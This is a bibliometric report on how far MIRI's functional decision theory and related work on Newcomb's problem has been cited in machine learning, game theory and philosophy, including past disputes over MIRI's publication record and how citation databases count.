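# How often machine learning and game theory cite MIRI and forum decision theory

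## The research being counted and how citations are measured

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Since about 2009, writers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have developed their own branch of it, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. The best-known version is functional decision theory (FDT). MIRI intended the work to help make advanced AI safe, and much of it borrows from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Citations are the usual evidence of whether researchers in machine learning and game theory have taken up the work. No published study appears to have measured this directly, so this report has to combine several kinds of count, each of which misses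 something.

### MIRI, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. MIRI produced most of its decision theory from 2013 to 2018, when its research concentrated on mathematical problems thought relevant to AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It now prioritises persuading the public and governments to stop AI development, and none of the papers it lists for 2024 and 2025 is about decision theory.

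LessWrong is a community blog that grew out of posts Yudkowsky wrote from 2006 on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Its activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A new full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. The same team builds the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research whose founders chose a forum over a journal or conference. It replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum. The Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched fully on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so adding the two sites' totals counts some posts twice.

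The decision theory work appeared in several forms. Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in a LessWrong post, "Towards a New Decision Theory", in August 2009. MIRI's publication list has Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory" (2010) as a working paper and "UDT with Known Search Order" (2014) as a technical report, meaning a paper that MIRI issued itself without outside review. The FDT paper is a preprint on arXiv, a public server for papers posted before or instead of journal publication. A few pieces were formally published, including *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by MIRI's Nate Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, which appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. Even so, its manuscript describes the dialogue behind FDT as "largely unpublished".

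Sometimes one piece of work took several of these forms in turn. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, began as a MIRI technical report, became an arXiv preprint, and then appeared, shortened and retitled, in a Springer conference volume. Its reference list includes Dai's LessWrong post among articles from *Philosophical Review* and *Synthese*. Soares and Fallenstein treated the post as ordinary literature, but most citation databases do not.

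### The idea, through Newcomb's problem

Papers that cite this work very often do so when discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if, and only if, she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

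Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news of having done it would be, and it recommends taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

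An agent following FDT also takes one box, but for another reason. To predict the agent, the predictor must have some model of how the agent decides, so the same decision function is in effect running in two places, like two calculators working the same sum. The agent asks which output of that function would have the best results, counting its results in both places. FDT does not treat a mere correlation this way. Suppose smoking and cancer were correlated only because the same lesion caused both. An agent following simple evidential decision theory would avoid smoking for that reason, but one following FDT would not, because the lesion is not computing anyone's decision. Timeless and updateless decision theory are earlier, related theories. In the updateless version, the agent chooses a whole policy, with an action for each thing it might observe, instead of one act at a time. In the rest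 of the discussion, "the FDT family" means these theories and the MIRI papers that develop or apply them.

Whether FDT gives the right answer is still in dispute. Causal decision theorists often reply that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrational people. A citation may come from either side, and a count does not distinguish them.

Such cases matter to machine learning and game theory because software can be copied, and one program can simulate another or read its code. In the twin prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, two identical reasoners each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, but each does better by defecting if the other's choice is held fixed. Causal reasoners therefore defect and get $1,000 each. FDT agents cooperate because the same reasoning determines both choices. Two copies of one AI system are, by construction, close to being identical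 reasoners.

Game theorists had already studied a related idea, program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another's code before acting. A 2014 paper on MIRI's list, by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, used provability logic to build programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other side will. At least one economics preprint also uses FDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), filed under theoretical economics, compares how FDT agents behave with how agents following causal and evidential decision theory do.

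### How a database arrives at a number

A paper's citation count depends on how a database's software processes documents. The software gathers documents, finds the list of references at the end of each, splits the list into entries, and tries to match each entry to a record already in the database. The paper's count is the number of documents with an entry that matched its record.

Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually open about these steps. In *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023) report that it draws on more than 50 sources, including arXiv, publishers, the registration agency Crossref and the institute's own web crawler. Software extracts the text of each PDF, labels the bibliography, and links its entries to papers by approximately matching titles and authors. A separate model compares records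 with similar titles and merges those it classifies as the same paper. Kinney and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult because authors sometimes release a new version under an almost completely different title.

Google Scholar has the broadest coverage. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* admit technical reports and preprints as well as journal and conference papers, and a PDF on an author's own site can qualify. They exclude news and magazine articles. The guidelines have no category for forum posts, and they require references to be formal entries under a heading such as "References". LessWrong posts typically cite through hyperlinks within sentences, so Google Scholar would probably count few of their citations even if it indexed them. Google Scholar groups the preprint, conference paper and journal article versions of a work and combines their citations, according to its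 *Publisher Support* page. Its broad coverage also leads to errors. LSE's *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2019) lists duplicate entries, wrong bibliographic details and non-scholarly material among the results.

OpenAlex is a nonprofit, open catalogue built from Crossref, repositories and other sources, as well as the data of Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft discontinued in 2021. According to its *Works Overview*, OpenAlex tries to group all copies of a paper, which it calls "locations", into one work, but this sometimes fails. *OpenAlex* (2025), an assessment of the catalogue, gives the example of a *Nature* article that had two unlinked records, one of which wrongly listed the medical index PubMed as its primary source. A technical report that sits only on an organisation's website, with no registered identifier, is also less certain to be included in OpenAlex than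 in Google Scholar, although older reports may have arrived with the Microsoft data.

OpenAlex counts also depend on when they are retrieved. In *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*, Priem (2025) announced a complete rewrite of OpenAlex on 4 November 2025, with better reading of references and 190 million added works. For publications from 2018 to 2024, the comparison *Walden* found that records assigned to repositories had risen from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, while those assigned to conferences had fallen by 42%. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so filtering OpenAlex by source type could give quite different results before and after that date.

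Scopus and Web of Science, the two large subscription databases, are deliberately selective. Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide* restricts Scopus to publications with a standard serial or book number, chiefly journals, books and conference proceedings. Scopus displays some arXiv preprints from 2017 onwards on author profiles, but according to Elsevier's support page *What are preprints?*, it excludes them from every metric, does not record citations to or from them, and does not link them to the published article. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, also leaves preprint citations out of the "Times Cited" figures in its core collection.

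When an indexed article cites something that Scopus does not index, such as a technical report or forum post, Scopus keeps a bare record of the cited item. It held about 227 million of these records in March 2023. Dai's post could therefore appear as a cited work, but its own references would not count towards anyone else's citation total.

Citation counts vary by database. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020), in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*, pooled about 3.07 million citations that six databases had found to 2,515 highly cited documents. Google Scholar found 88% of them, Microsoft Academic 60%, Dimensions 54%, and Scopus between 54% and 60%. The sample came from Google Scholar's list of classic papers and contained only very well-known work in English. The gap between Google Scholar and Scopus is likely to be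 wider for MIRI's decision theory, because so much of it, and probably of the work that cites it, never appeared in a journal.

A paper by Andrew Critch shows where the differences come from. It went onto arXiv in 2016 as "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents" and into *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 under a longer title, which opens "A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem" and ends by naming open-source game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve documents cite it. Three are journal articles that cite the 2019 version and two are journal articles that cite the 2016 preprint. Four are themselves preprints, one citing the 2019 version and three the 2016 one. The last three are a technical report on an organisation's website, which cites the 2016 version, and two LessWrong posts. If the databases follow their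 stated rules and read every reference correctly, the journal article gets these counts:

| Database | Citations shown | What accounts for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 10 | Pools both versions; omits the posts |
| Semantic Scholar | 10, or 4 if it fails to merge the versions | The change of title makes matching harder |
| OpenAlex | 9, or 4 if it fails to merge the versions | Assumes that the website report is missing |
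| Scopus or Web of Science | 3 | Only journal articles citing the journal version |

The paper's influence is the same in every row. Counts of three and ten can both be correct, so a citation count is nearly useless without its source and date.

### Who is citing whom

Even a complete count mixes very different kinds of citation. A self-citation ordinarily means an author citing their own earlier work, as when Yudkowsky and Soares cite Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. That definition is too narrow for a small, close-knit literature. A citation can also be internal to an organisation, as when a MIRI researcher cites a colleague's technical report. More loosely, it can be internal to a research community, as when a LessWrong writer who has never worked at MIRI cites its papers, or a MIRI paper cites Dai's post.

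Databases can usually detect only author-level self-citation. Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label, for instance, excludes citations between papers that share an author, but not other kinds of self-citation. An outside citation, in the strict sense needed here, comes from authors with no employment, funding or co-authorship ties to the community that produced the cited work. Somebody has to check those ties by hand, and deciding who belongs to a community is partly a judgement. The economics preprint on FDT can't be classed as outside use from its subject category alone, because the category doesn't show who funded the work or who wrote with whom.

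Citation is one-way when one group cites another much more often than it is cited back. Comparing the share of references that each group gives the other can exaggerate this imbalance when the groups differ in size. If there were 100 papers on decision theory and 100,000 on machine learning, and every author picked references at random from the combined set, about 999 in every 1,000 decision theory references would go to machine learning. Only about 1 in 1,000 machine learning references would go to decision theory, even though neither group was ignoring the other. If the reference lists were of similar length, the total number of citations in each direction would be about the same. A claim of neglect needs a comparison with a baseline like this, or at least a set of papers close enough in subject that a citation would be natural.

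Citation totals also depend on what is counted. MIRI's publication list includes a survey of AI experts' forecasts and a paper on safely interruptible agents, so a total for the organisation measures MIRI's overall visibility and may include few citations of its decision theory work. A total for a single paper avoids that problem but doesn't show who is citing it. Counts by post, such as LessWrong's tally of links from one post to another, measure attention inside the forum. Of these methods, only reading the reference lists of selected machine learning or game theory papers can show where citations are missing, such as when a paper on agents reading each other's code cites nothing from MIRI. A co-authorship map can then show whether twenty citing papers come from twenty independent groups or from the same four people.

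## Publication and citation counts for MIRI as an organisation

People have argued over MIRI's publication record since at least 2014, mostly without separating its decision theory from its other work.

### The 2014 dispute

The best-documented argument began on the blogging site Tumblr. A user called su3su2u1, who said they had a physics PhD and worked in machine learning, objected to effective altruists giving money to MIRI and called it "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". Yudkowsky was writing a long Harry Potter fan fiction at the time. Scott Alexander (2014) described the exchange at length in *Tumblr on MIRI*. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had done odd jobs for MIRI once or twice, defended it alongside two others, one of them a MIRI employee.

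Su3su2u1's main evidence was the publication list on MIRI's website, where su3su2u1 counted 6 peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations for the organisation's entire existence, then about 14 years. Computer scientists publish much of their best work in refereed conference proceedings, but su3su2u1 didn't report how many of the 13 presentations were refereed, so the number of refereed publications could have been anything from 6 to 19.

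The rest of su3su2u1's case made quantitative comparisons without supporting figures. Su3su2u1 wrote that most physics students publish about as many papers on their own by the end of a PhD as MIRI had, in roughly half the time. Su3su2u1 also claimed that one of their own physics papers had more citations than everything MIRI had ever published in peer-reviewed journals. Su3su2u1 gave neither citation count, and readers could not look up a paper by a pseudonymous author. Even if the claim was true, physics had far more people who might cite a paper than MIRI's subjects did in 2014.

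Su3su2u1 also charged that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, mostly cited each other, and that nobody else in academia was paying attention. This was also an assertion, unsupported by any count of citing papers. Alexander replied that his own impression was that a typical MIRI paper cited Bostrom a lot but also tended to cite Hutter, Yampolskiy and Goertzel, so the circle had four or five members instead of two. He argued that small specialities often look like this, and gave the example of a psychiatric screening questionnaire that three or four teams study while mostly talking to one another.

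Alexander had one concrete citation from outside the circle. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, one of the most widely used in AI, cites Yudkowsky in discussing whether AI could end the human race. Read literally, "no one in academia" is therefore false. But Russell was due to attend MIRI's next workshop, and the citation concerned AI risk, not decision theory. Neither side checked the citing authors' affiliations, which was the only way to test the wider charge.

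MIRI's defenders had several explanations for the low numbers. One was that the field was new. Much of MIRI's earlier research dealt with when advanced AI might arrive and how worried people should be, and someone writing about the details of a learning algorithm had no reason to cite it. MIRI's mathematical work on decision theory and the "Löbian obstacle", a logical barrier to a system trusting the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does, touches on larger fields, but its researchers would enter those fields as outsiders. These are reasonable explanations for why citations might be slow to come, but they do not dispute the low counts.

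Another explanation was that MIRI had only just turned to mathematics. Its April 2013 plan called for less outreach and more technical research. Su3su2u1 rejected this as a rewriting of history, having seen talks well before 2013 in which the organisation called developing the theory of safe AI its primary purpose. Both accounts have some support. The organisation's 2008 website, which Alexander quotes, listed research, education and outreach as aims, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the shift in actual effort to 2013. If that date is right, the 2014 count, made three years before the FDT paper, covered at most about a year of the period in which MIRI produced most of its decision theory.

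The MIRI employee also blamed a staff shortage. MIRI had two new researchers and wanted a full-time science writer to turn results into publishable papers, and Yudkowsky was slow at formal technical writing. Other defenders argued that citations were a bad target, because academics who need papers and citations spend much of their time formatting, submitting and resubmitting, and an organisation with independent funding could spend that time on research.

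Su3su2u1 thought this missed the point because, if MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, citations were a more direct measure of whether they had than endorsements from famous people. Su3su2u1 added that people with PhDs who had worked with MIRI didn't seem to cite it in their work elsewhere. That would be significant if true, since those people knew the research well, but again there was no count.

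Comments under the post raised a more practical reason for outsiders to hold back. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, called it silly to measure output by number of papers, but considered a mathematical result "half-baked" if it stayed a LessWrong post or a white paper. A research mathematician agreed that a surprising number of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document. Su3su2u1 had made a similar complaint that MIRI's work on Löb's theorem looked interesting and probably correct but had not been peer reviewed. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's paper in that line of work five years later.

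According to Alexander, both sides more or less agreed by the end that MIRI had done badly at getting results published and cited in journals. They still disagreed about whether a small organisation in a new field should have done better.

### Papers per person, and what counts as a paper

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the effective altruism movement, assessed MIRI's research. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months, and Open Philanthropy recruited four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review the written ones. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper, on a proof system that can reason about itself, impressed its outside reviewer. Overall, the advisers thought the five results resembled one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted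 that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

One of the reviewers later denied that the panel had reached that verdict by counting papers. The panel judged the quality of a selection of work that leaned towards newer staff at the funder's request. Its verdict suggests that specialists might read the work and still not find much to use, an explanation for low citations that is less favourable to MIRI than those its defenders gave in 2014. However, none of the five results was about decision theory. Four concerned uncertainty about mathematical statements and the other concerned self-reference.

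In the arguments around the grant, one sceptic complained in 2016, without citing figures, that MIRI had heavily promoted timeless and updateless decision theory but that both had remained obscure. MIRI replied, also without figures, that professional decision theorists had shown a lot of interest at a conference in Cambridge the year before.

Two years later, MIRI's publication record was in dispute again, this time because Open Philanthropy had given it a much larger grant, $3.75 million, with only a brief public explanation. On the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, a philosopher of science pointed out that MIRI's website listed no journal article since 2015. One respondent, who had drafted a study of MIRI's output about two years earlier, recalled comparing it very broadly with groups such as Norwegian computer scientists, who had produced about 0.5 to 1 paper per person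 per year. MIRI's rate had seemed roughly the same when its peer-reviewed technical work was counted.

This is the only per-person figure from these arguments, and it is weak. The respondent was recalling an unpublished draft and did not list the papers, years or staff used in the calculation. The respondent also disclosed benefiting from Open Philanthropy's funding and donating to MIRI, and would not have been surprised to find research groups that did better. MIRI's researchers had no university teaching to do, so matching a country's academics may not be very impressive.

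A rough check suggests that the figure is at least possible. By its own count, MIRI put out 10 papers on its technical agendas in the 15 months from January 2015 to March 2016, or 8 a year. For a research staff of anywhere from 8 to 16 people, that is 0.5 to 1 paper per person a year. But the 10 included preprints, so the rate for peer-reviewed papers must have been lower.

MIRI looked dismal compared with su3su2u1's productive physicists but ordinary compared with Norwegian computer scientists, so the choice of comparison group matters a lot. Neither group worked on questions similar to MIRI's.

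The participants also disagreed about what to count. The philosopher at first found nothing in prestigious conference proceedings after 2015 either, then corrected this to five conference papers in 2016, some of which looked like technical reports, and none in 2017. Respondents pointed to two papers at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a well-regarded machine learning conference, though one did not list MIRI as an affiliation for either author. They also cited a version of MIRI's work on logical induction in the 2017 proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that draws both game theorists and computer scientists. The philosopher had not seen that paper on MIRI's website, so even a careful count from an organisation's own list can be too low.

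Part of the disagreement came from the word "conference". The philosopher counted peer-reviewed proceedings as publications, and accepted that they often mattered more in AI than journals did, but did not count talks. Another respondent mentioned that the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a philosophy meeting, had accepted a paper on FDT. By the philosopher's standard, acceptance for a talk would not add to MIRI's total, although it might do more than a technical report to bring FDT to decision theorists' attention.

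### The Riedel and Deibel database

Riedel and Deibel published a more systematic count in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on 22 December 2020. To help donors compare organisations, they collected research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They covered 17 organisations, including MIRI, FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley.

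Riedel and Deibel assembled the papers by asking the organisations for lists and by going through existing reviews and bibliographies. Their main analysis used about 360 items from 2016 to 2020 in traditional academic formats, such as journal articles, conference papers, preprints and white papers. The database held roughly 570 more items, including older papers, blog posts and work from other institutions, but they left these out of the organisation totals because the database's coverage of them was too patchy.

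Riedel and Deibel included a paper if it was motivated by concern about transformative AI and contributed substantively to the problem. They excluded papers that would probably have been written without that concern. They did not require peer review, and they generally included work on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI. They classified philosophy about Newcomb's problem as technical safety when it was directly relevant to the design of AI.

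This rule favoured MIRI. A machine learning researcher complained that the database leaned towards work from known safety organisations. It included a paper on making image classifiers more robust that had DeepMind co-authors, but missed another from the same year with the same first author, no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The researcher also suspected that a minor MIRI paper on verifying neural networks would have qualified when more successful academic papers on the subject had not. Riedel conceded that this was possible, partly because a MIRI paper would openly state its connection to AI safety, making its motive easier for a non-specialist to see.

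Riedel and Deibel then linked each paper to organisations, usually because an author had listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding. They collected citation counts from Google Scholar using a plug-in for Zotero, a reference manager. They filled gaps by hand and corrected a couple of cases in which the plug-in had matched the wrong paper. The counts were totals up to the day of collection, with no record of when each citation had occurred.

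Finally, Riedel and Deibel split the credit for each paper equally among the organisations it belonged to. If a paper with 60 citations belonged to both MIRI and FHI, each received half a paper and 30 "fractional" citations. This prevents double counting, but an organisation that had only funded some of the work would get as much credit as one that employed four of the five authors. Riedel and Deibel accepted this because they had no practical way to work out who had contributed what.

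Riedel and Deibel published the organisation totals as charts. They named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers, so MIRI was evidently not near the top. Citations were so unequal that they had to enlarge part of the chart to make the smaller organisations visible. The underlying spreadsheet is still available as they released it, so anyone can recompute the totals, but only as of December 2020.

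The two compilers called the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations "massive" and considered citations, at best, a measure of how much people had discussed a paper. They also warned that papers on the borders of AI safety, on subjects such as self-driving cars or the interpretation of neural networks, have wider audiences and can dominate the rankings. The number of technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and the compilers could not tell whether the cause was the pandemic, missing papers or a move to blog posts.

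### Research that MIRI kept private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep new research private by default, releasing a result only if it had a specific reason to. Its researchers kept working, but most of their work could no longer be included in publication counts or cited by outsiders. Riedel and Deibel noted that, apart from some blog posts, the only 2020 MIRI papers in their database had first appeared as preprints several years earlier.

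The dating of papers makes the effect easy to miss. A preprint was counted under the year it first appeared, but if a journal later accepted it, its date moved to the year of publication. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had been available since at least 2017 but counted as a 2020 paper. A reader of the yearly figures could think MIRI was still producing decision theory for publication in 2020, when it was finishing older work.

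A figure for papers per person in 2019 or 2020 would therefore mostly reflect the policy. The policy affected citation totals less, since papers that were already public could still be cited. The main papers on FDT and its predecessors were out before the policy began, so it is a poor explanation for any neglect of them, though it may have kept later improvements from readers who would have found them useful.

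### What an organisation total contains

Three of MIRI's best-known papers show how misleading its total could be. "Corrigibility" (2015) is about how to build an AI system that does not resist correction or shutdown. "Logical Induction" (2016) gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems" (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, is about trained neural networks that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, and how that objective might differ from the one their developers trained them on.

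All three concern how an agent reasons or what it pursues, which gives them some connection to decision theory. But someone can cite any of them without having an opinion on Newcomb's problem or having heard of FDT. The work on learned optimisation has the most obvious audience in machine learning because it is about what training does to a model.

The years that Riedel and Deibel chose make the mixture more lopsided. Applying their dating rules to these papers and to the decision theory described earlier gives the following:

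| Work | Subject | Year | Within the 2016–2020 totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Timeless Decision Theory" | Decision theory | 2010 | No |
| Bárász and colleagues | Cooperation between programs | 2014 | No |
| *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | Decision theory | 2015 | No |
| "Corrigibility" | Correcting and shutting down AI systems | 2015 | No |
| "Logical Induction" | Uncertainty about mathematics | 2016 | Yes |
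| *Functional Decision Theory* | Decision theory | 2017 | Yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Objectives that models acquire in training | 2019 | Yes |
| Critch's paper on Löb's theorem | Cooperation between programs | 2019 | Yes |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | Decision theory | 2020 | Yes |

Several of the founding papers were published outside the period, so citations to them don't count towards MIRI's total, even if the citing papers appeared in 2020. Dai's 2009 post on updateless decision theory would be excluded both because it is too old and because it is web content. A popular paper on learned optimisation could raise MIRI's total sharply even if FDT gained no new readers. Riedel and Deibel divided the literature only into technical work and broader work on forecasting, policy and strategy, and listed finer categories as a future improvement. No published count appears to break MIRI's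 citations down by subject.

### More recent counts

Newer surveys of AI safety research are larger but contain less about MIRI. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, does not mention MIRI. It estimates that researchers released about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers. Google released the largest number of highly cited articles, followed by Stanford and MIT.

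ETO counted a different literature. Its total is more than 80 times the roughly 360 items in Riedel and Deibel's analysis, although the periods are of similar length. The clusters it singled out covered subjects such as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explaining a model's outputs, and most people who write about those subjects have no particular interest in transformative AI. MIRI's absence from the leading names in such a large field is unsurprising.

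ETO's citation averages go out of date quickly. ETO first reported an average of 33 citations per AI safety article. Its *AI safety*, using data from 13 December 2024, reported an average of 45 for almost the same number of articles from the same years. Comparing MIRI's December 2020 counts with either average would make MIRI look worse than it was, because the other papers had had longer to collect citations.

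No count of publications or citations by organisation from 2025 or 2026 appears to include MIRI. The closest source is a 2026 database of AI safety papers described in *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, but the post gives no totals by organisation. The compiler started with about 350 papers and found some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude models then read the roughly 3,000 that they had confidently classified as AI safety. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

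Even if it gave such totals, it would be a poor source on MIRI's decision theory, because most of that work predates 2020. The compiler also warns that the method under-represents blog posts and other work not on arXiv, and that the choice of starting papers biases the result. The method would not have sent Claude a decision theory paper that cited Nozick, Yudkowsky and a few philosophers but fewer than three of the 350 starting papers.

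## Citations to the functional decision theory papers

Counting citations paper by paper excludes MIRI's other research, but of the five main papers in the FDT family, only *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a recent count with both a date and a list of the citing works. In November 2025, PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, listed 13 works that cite it.

The other four are Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the FDT preprint by Yudkowsky and Soares, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, which is about programs that read each other's code. Google Scholar and similar databases show current citation totals for papers like these but don't keep the earlier ones. Riedel and Deibel's spreadsheet should include a count for the FDT preprint, but that count would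 now be six years old. Nobody appears to have published newer figures for any of the four.

| Paper | First public version | Formal publication | Recent dated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Timeless Decision Theory" | 2010, MIRI working paper | None on MIRI's list | None |
| *Robust Cooperation* | January 2014, arXiv | Shortened version at a 2014 workshop | None |
| *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* | MIRI technical report, then arXiv | Shortened and retitled, in a 2015 conference volume | None |
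| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | March 2017, manuscript | May 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy* | 13 (PhilArchive, November 2025) |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | October 2017, arXiv | None on MIRI's list | None |

Even current citation totals would be hard to interpret, because the same ideas appear under several titles. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) announced a workshop version of the work by Barasz and colleagues and described it as essentially a shortened version of the original. The two versions have different titles and first authors, so databases may split citations to the same result between them. Authors today also have little reason to cite the 2010 paper, since LessWrong's wiki page *Timeless Decision Theory* (2025) says that FDT has replaced the theory.

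Some citations to FDT itself go to the preprint and others go to the journal article. Adding the two totals would double-count works that cite both. In a hypothetical case where 40 works cited the preprint and 13 cited the article, between 40 and 53 works would cite the theory, depending on how many cited both.

### Which fields the citations come from

PhilArchive's list is short enough to sort by hand. The table below groups the works first by the field of the journal or encyclopedia that published them, and then by subject, based on their titles and abstracts. In the subject grouping, works about the goals or design of AI systems count as AI safety.

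| Field | By venue | By subject |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, including decision theory and ethics | 10 | 9 |
| AI safety | 0 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 0 | 0 |
| Game theory | 0 | 0 |
| Other or unpublished | 3 | 2 |

Both AI safety papers appeared in philosophy journals, so the venue column counts them in a different row. The three works in the last row of that column are an article in a journal on the ethics of technology, an unpublished manuscript, and a paper forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, a journal that both economists and philosophers read. Classing that journal as game theory would raise the game theory count from zero to one, but the paper itself compares evidential and causal decision theory.

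Levinstein co-wrote two of the 13 works, which leaves 11 that are not self-citations. The number of outside citations may be lower, because some of the other authors may have ties to MIRI or its funders. In the abstract text that PhilArchive displays, FDT is mentioned by name only once, in one of Levinstein's papers. This is a crude test, because PhilArchive shortens long abstracts and a paper can discuss a theory at length without naming it in the abstract. Still, it suggests that FDT is a side topic in most of these works.

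The zeros for machine learning and game theory are only weak evidence that those fields don't cite the papers. PhilArchive mainly covers philosophy, and it invites users to add missing citations, which a machine learning researcher is unlikely to do. A conference paper on learning agents could cite *Cheating Death in Damascus* without appearing on the list.

There is no comparable list for sorting the other four papers' citations by field. The FDT preprint has at least one citation from economic theory, in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, which calls FDT "fairly new" and causal decision theory the current standard in both decision theory and computer science. The arXiv categories can't replace such a list because they reflect a preprint's intended readers rather than the people who later cited it. Yudkowsky and Soares filed their preprint under artificial intelligence,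 and Barasz and colleagues filed theirs under computer science and game theory.

### How the counts compare with other papers

Thirteen citations would be very few for a machine learning paper, but philosophers publish and cite less, so a fairer comparison is "Why Take Both Boxes?" Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published it in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2019, and it is close to *Cheating Death in Damascus* in age and subject. Both papers offer counterexamples to the idea that an agent should never choose an option if another would cause a better result whatever the state of the world. PhilArchive lists 30 citations for "Why Take Both Boxes?", more than twice as many. That figure is undated, but the same listing shows 23 citations for an encyclopedia entry, the same number as in the November 2025 list, so the two counts are probably close in time. Wells's "Equal Opportunity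 and Newcomb's Problem", published in *Mind* in the same year, has 20 citations on PhilArchive.

Two papers on neighbouring subjects, both published in 2021, had far fewer citations in the November 2025 list. "The Evidentialist's Wager" (*The Journal of Philosophy*) had 3, and "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" (*The Philosophical Quarterly*) had 4. Both cite *Cheating Death in Damascus* and are slightly younger, so they are not a proper sample. Still, by comparison with them, 13 is a respectable number for a recent decision theory paper on this index, though well below the count for the most discussed work.

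The paper gained about 2.4 citations a year counting from the journal's issue of May 2020, but only about 1.5 a year counting from the manuscript's release in March 2017. The higher rate overstates how well cited the paper is for its age, because PhilArchive's list contains works from 2018 and 2019 and so evidently includes citations to the manuscript.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Jakob Foerster and five co-authors, is the closest match in age to the FDT preprint from multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at once. Its agents take account of how their own behaviour will change what the other agents learn. The paper went onto arXiv on 13 September 2017, 30 days before the FDT preprint, and is also filed under artificial intelligence. It appeared in 2018 at AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems.

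No published source appears to give citation counts for these two papers from the same database on the same date, so their ratio is unknown. The ratio could also depend heavily on the database. Scopus leaves out preprints, so it could show hundreds of citations for Foerster's paper and none for the FDT preprint even if equal numbers of people had cited each. Google Scholar would be fairer because it includes preprints.

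Career citation totals give a rough idea of the size of academic decision theory. Leiter Reports' *Most cited living philosophers with Google Scholar pages who work in decision* (2025) ranks people who have most of their citations in decision theory, game theory, rational choice and related areas. Brian Skyrms led with 15,100 citations, followed by Christian List with 15,000, while third place had fewer than 8,000. Work on rational choice can therefore attract thousands of citations over a career, but these totals, which come from a much broader index than PhilArchive, are no guide to how many citations a single paper on Newcomb's problem is likely to receive.

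### A rejection and an acceptance

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to publish the FDT paper in a philosophy journal. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed it and later wrote in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that he had recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz does not name the journal.

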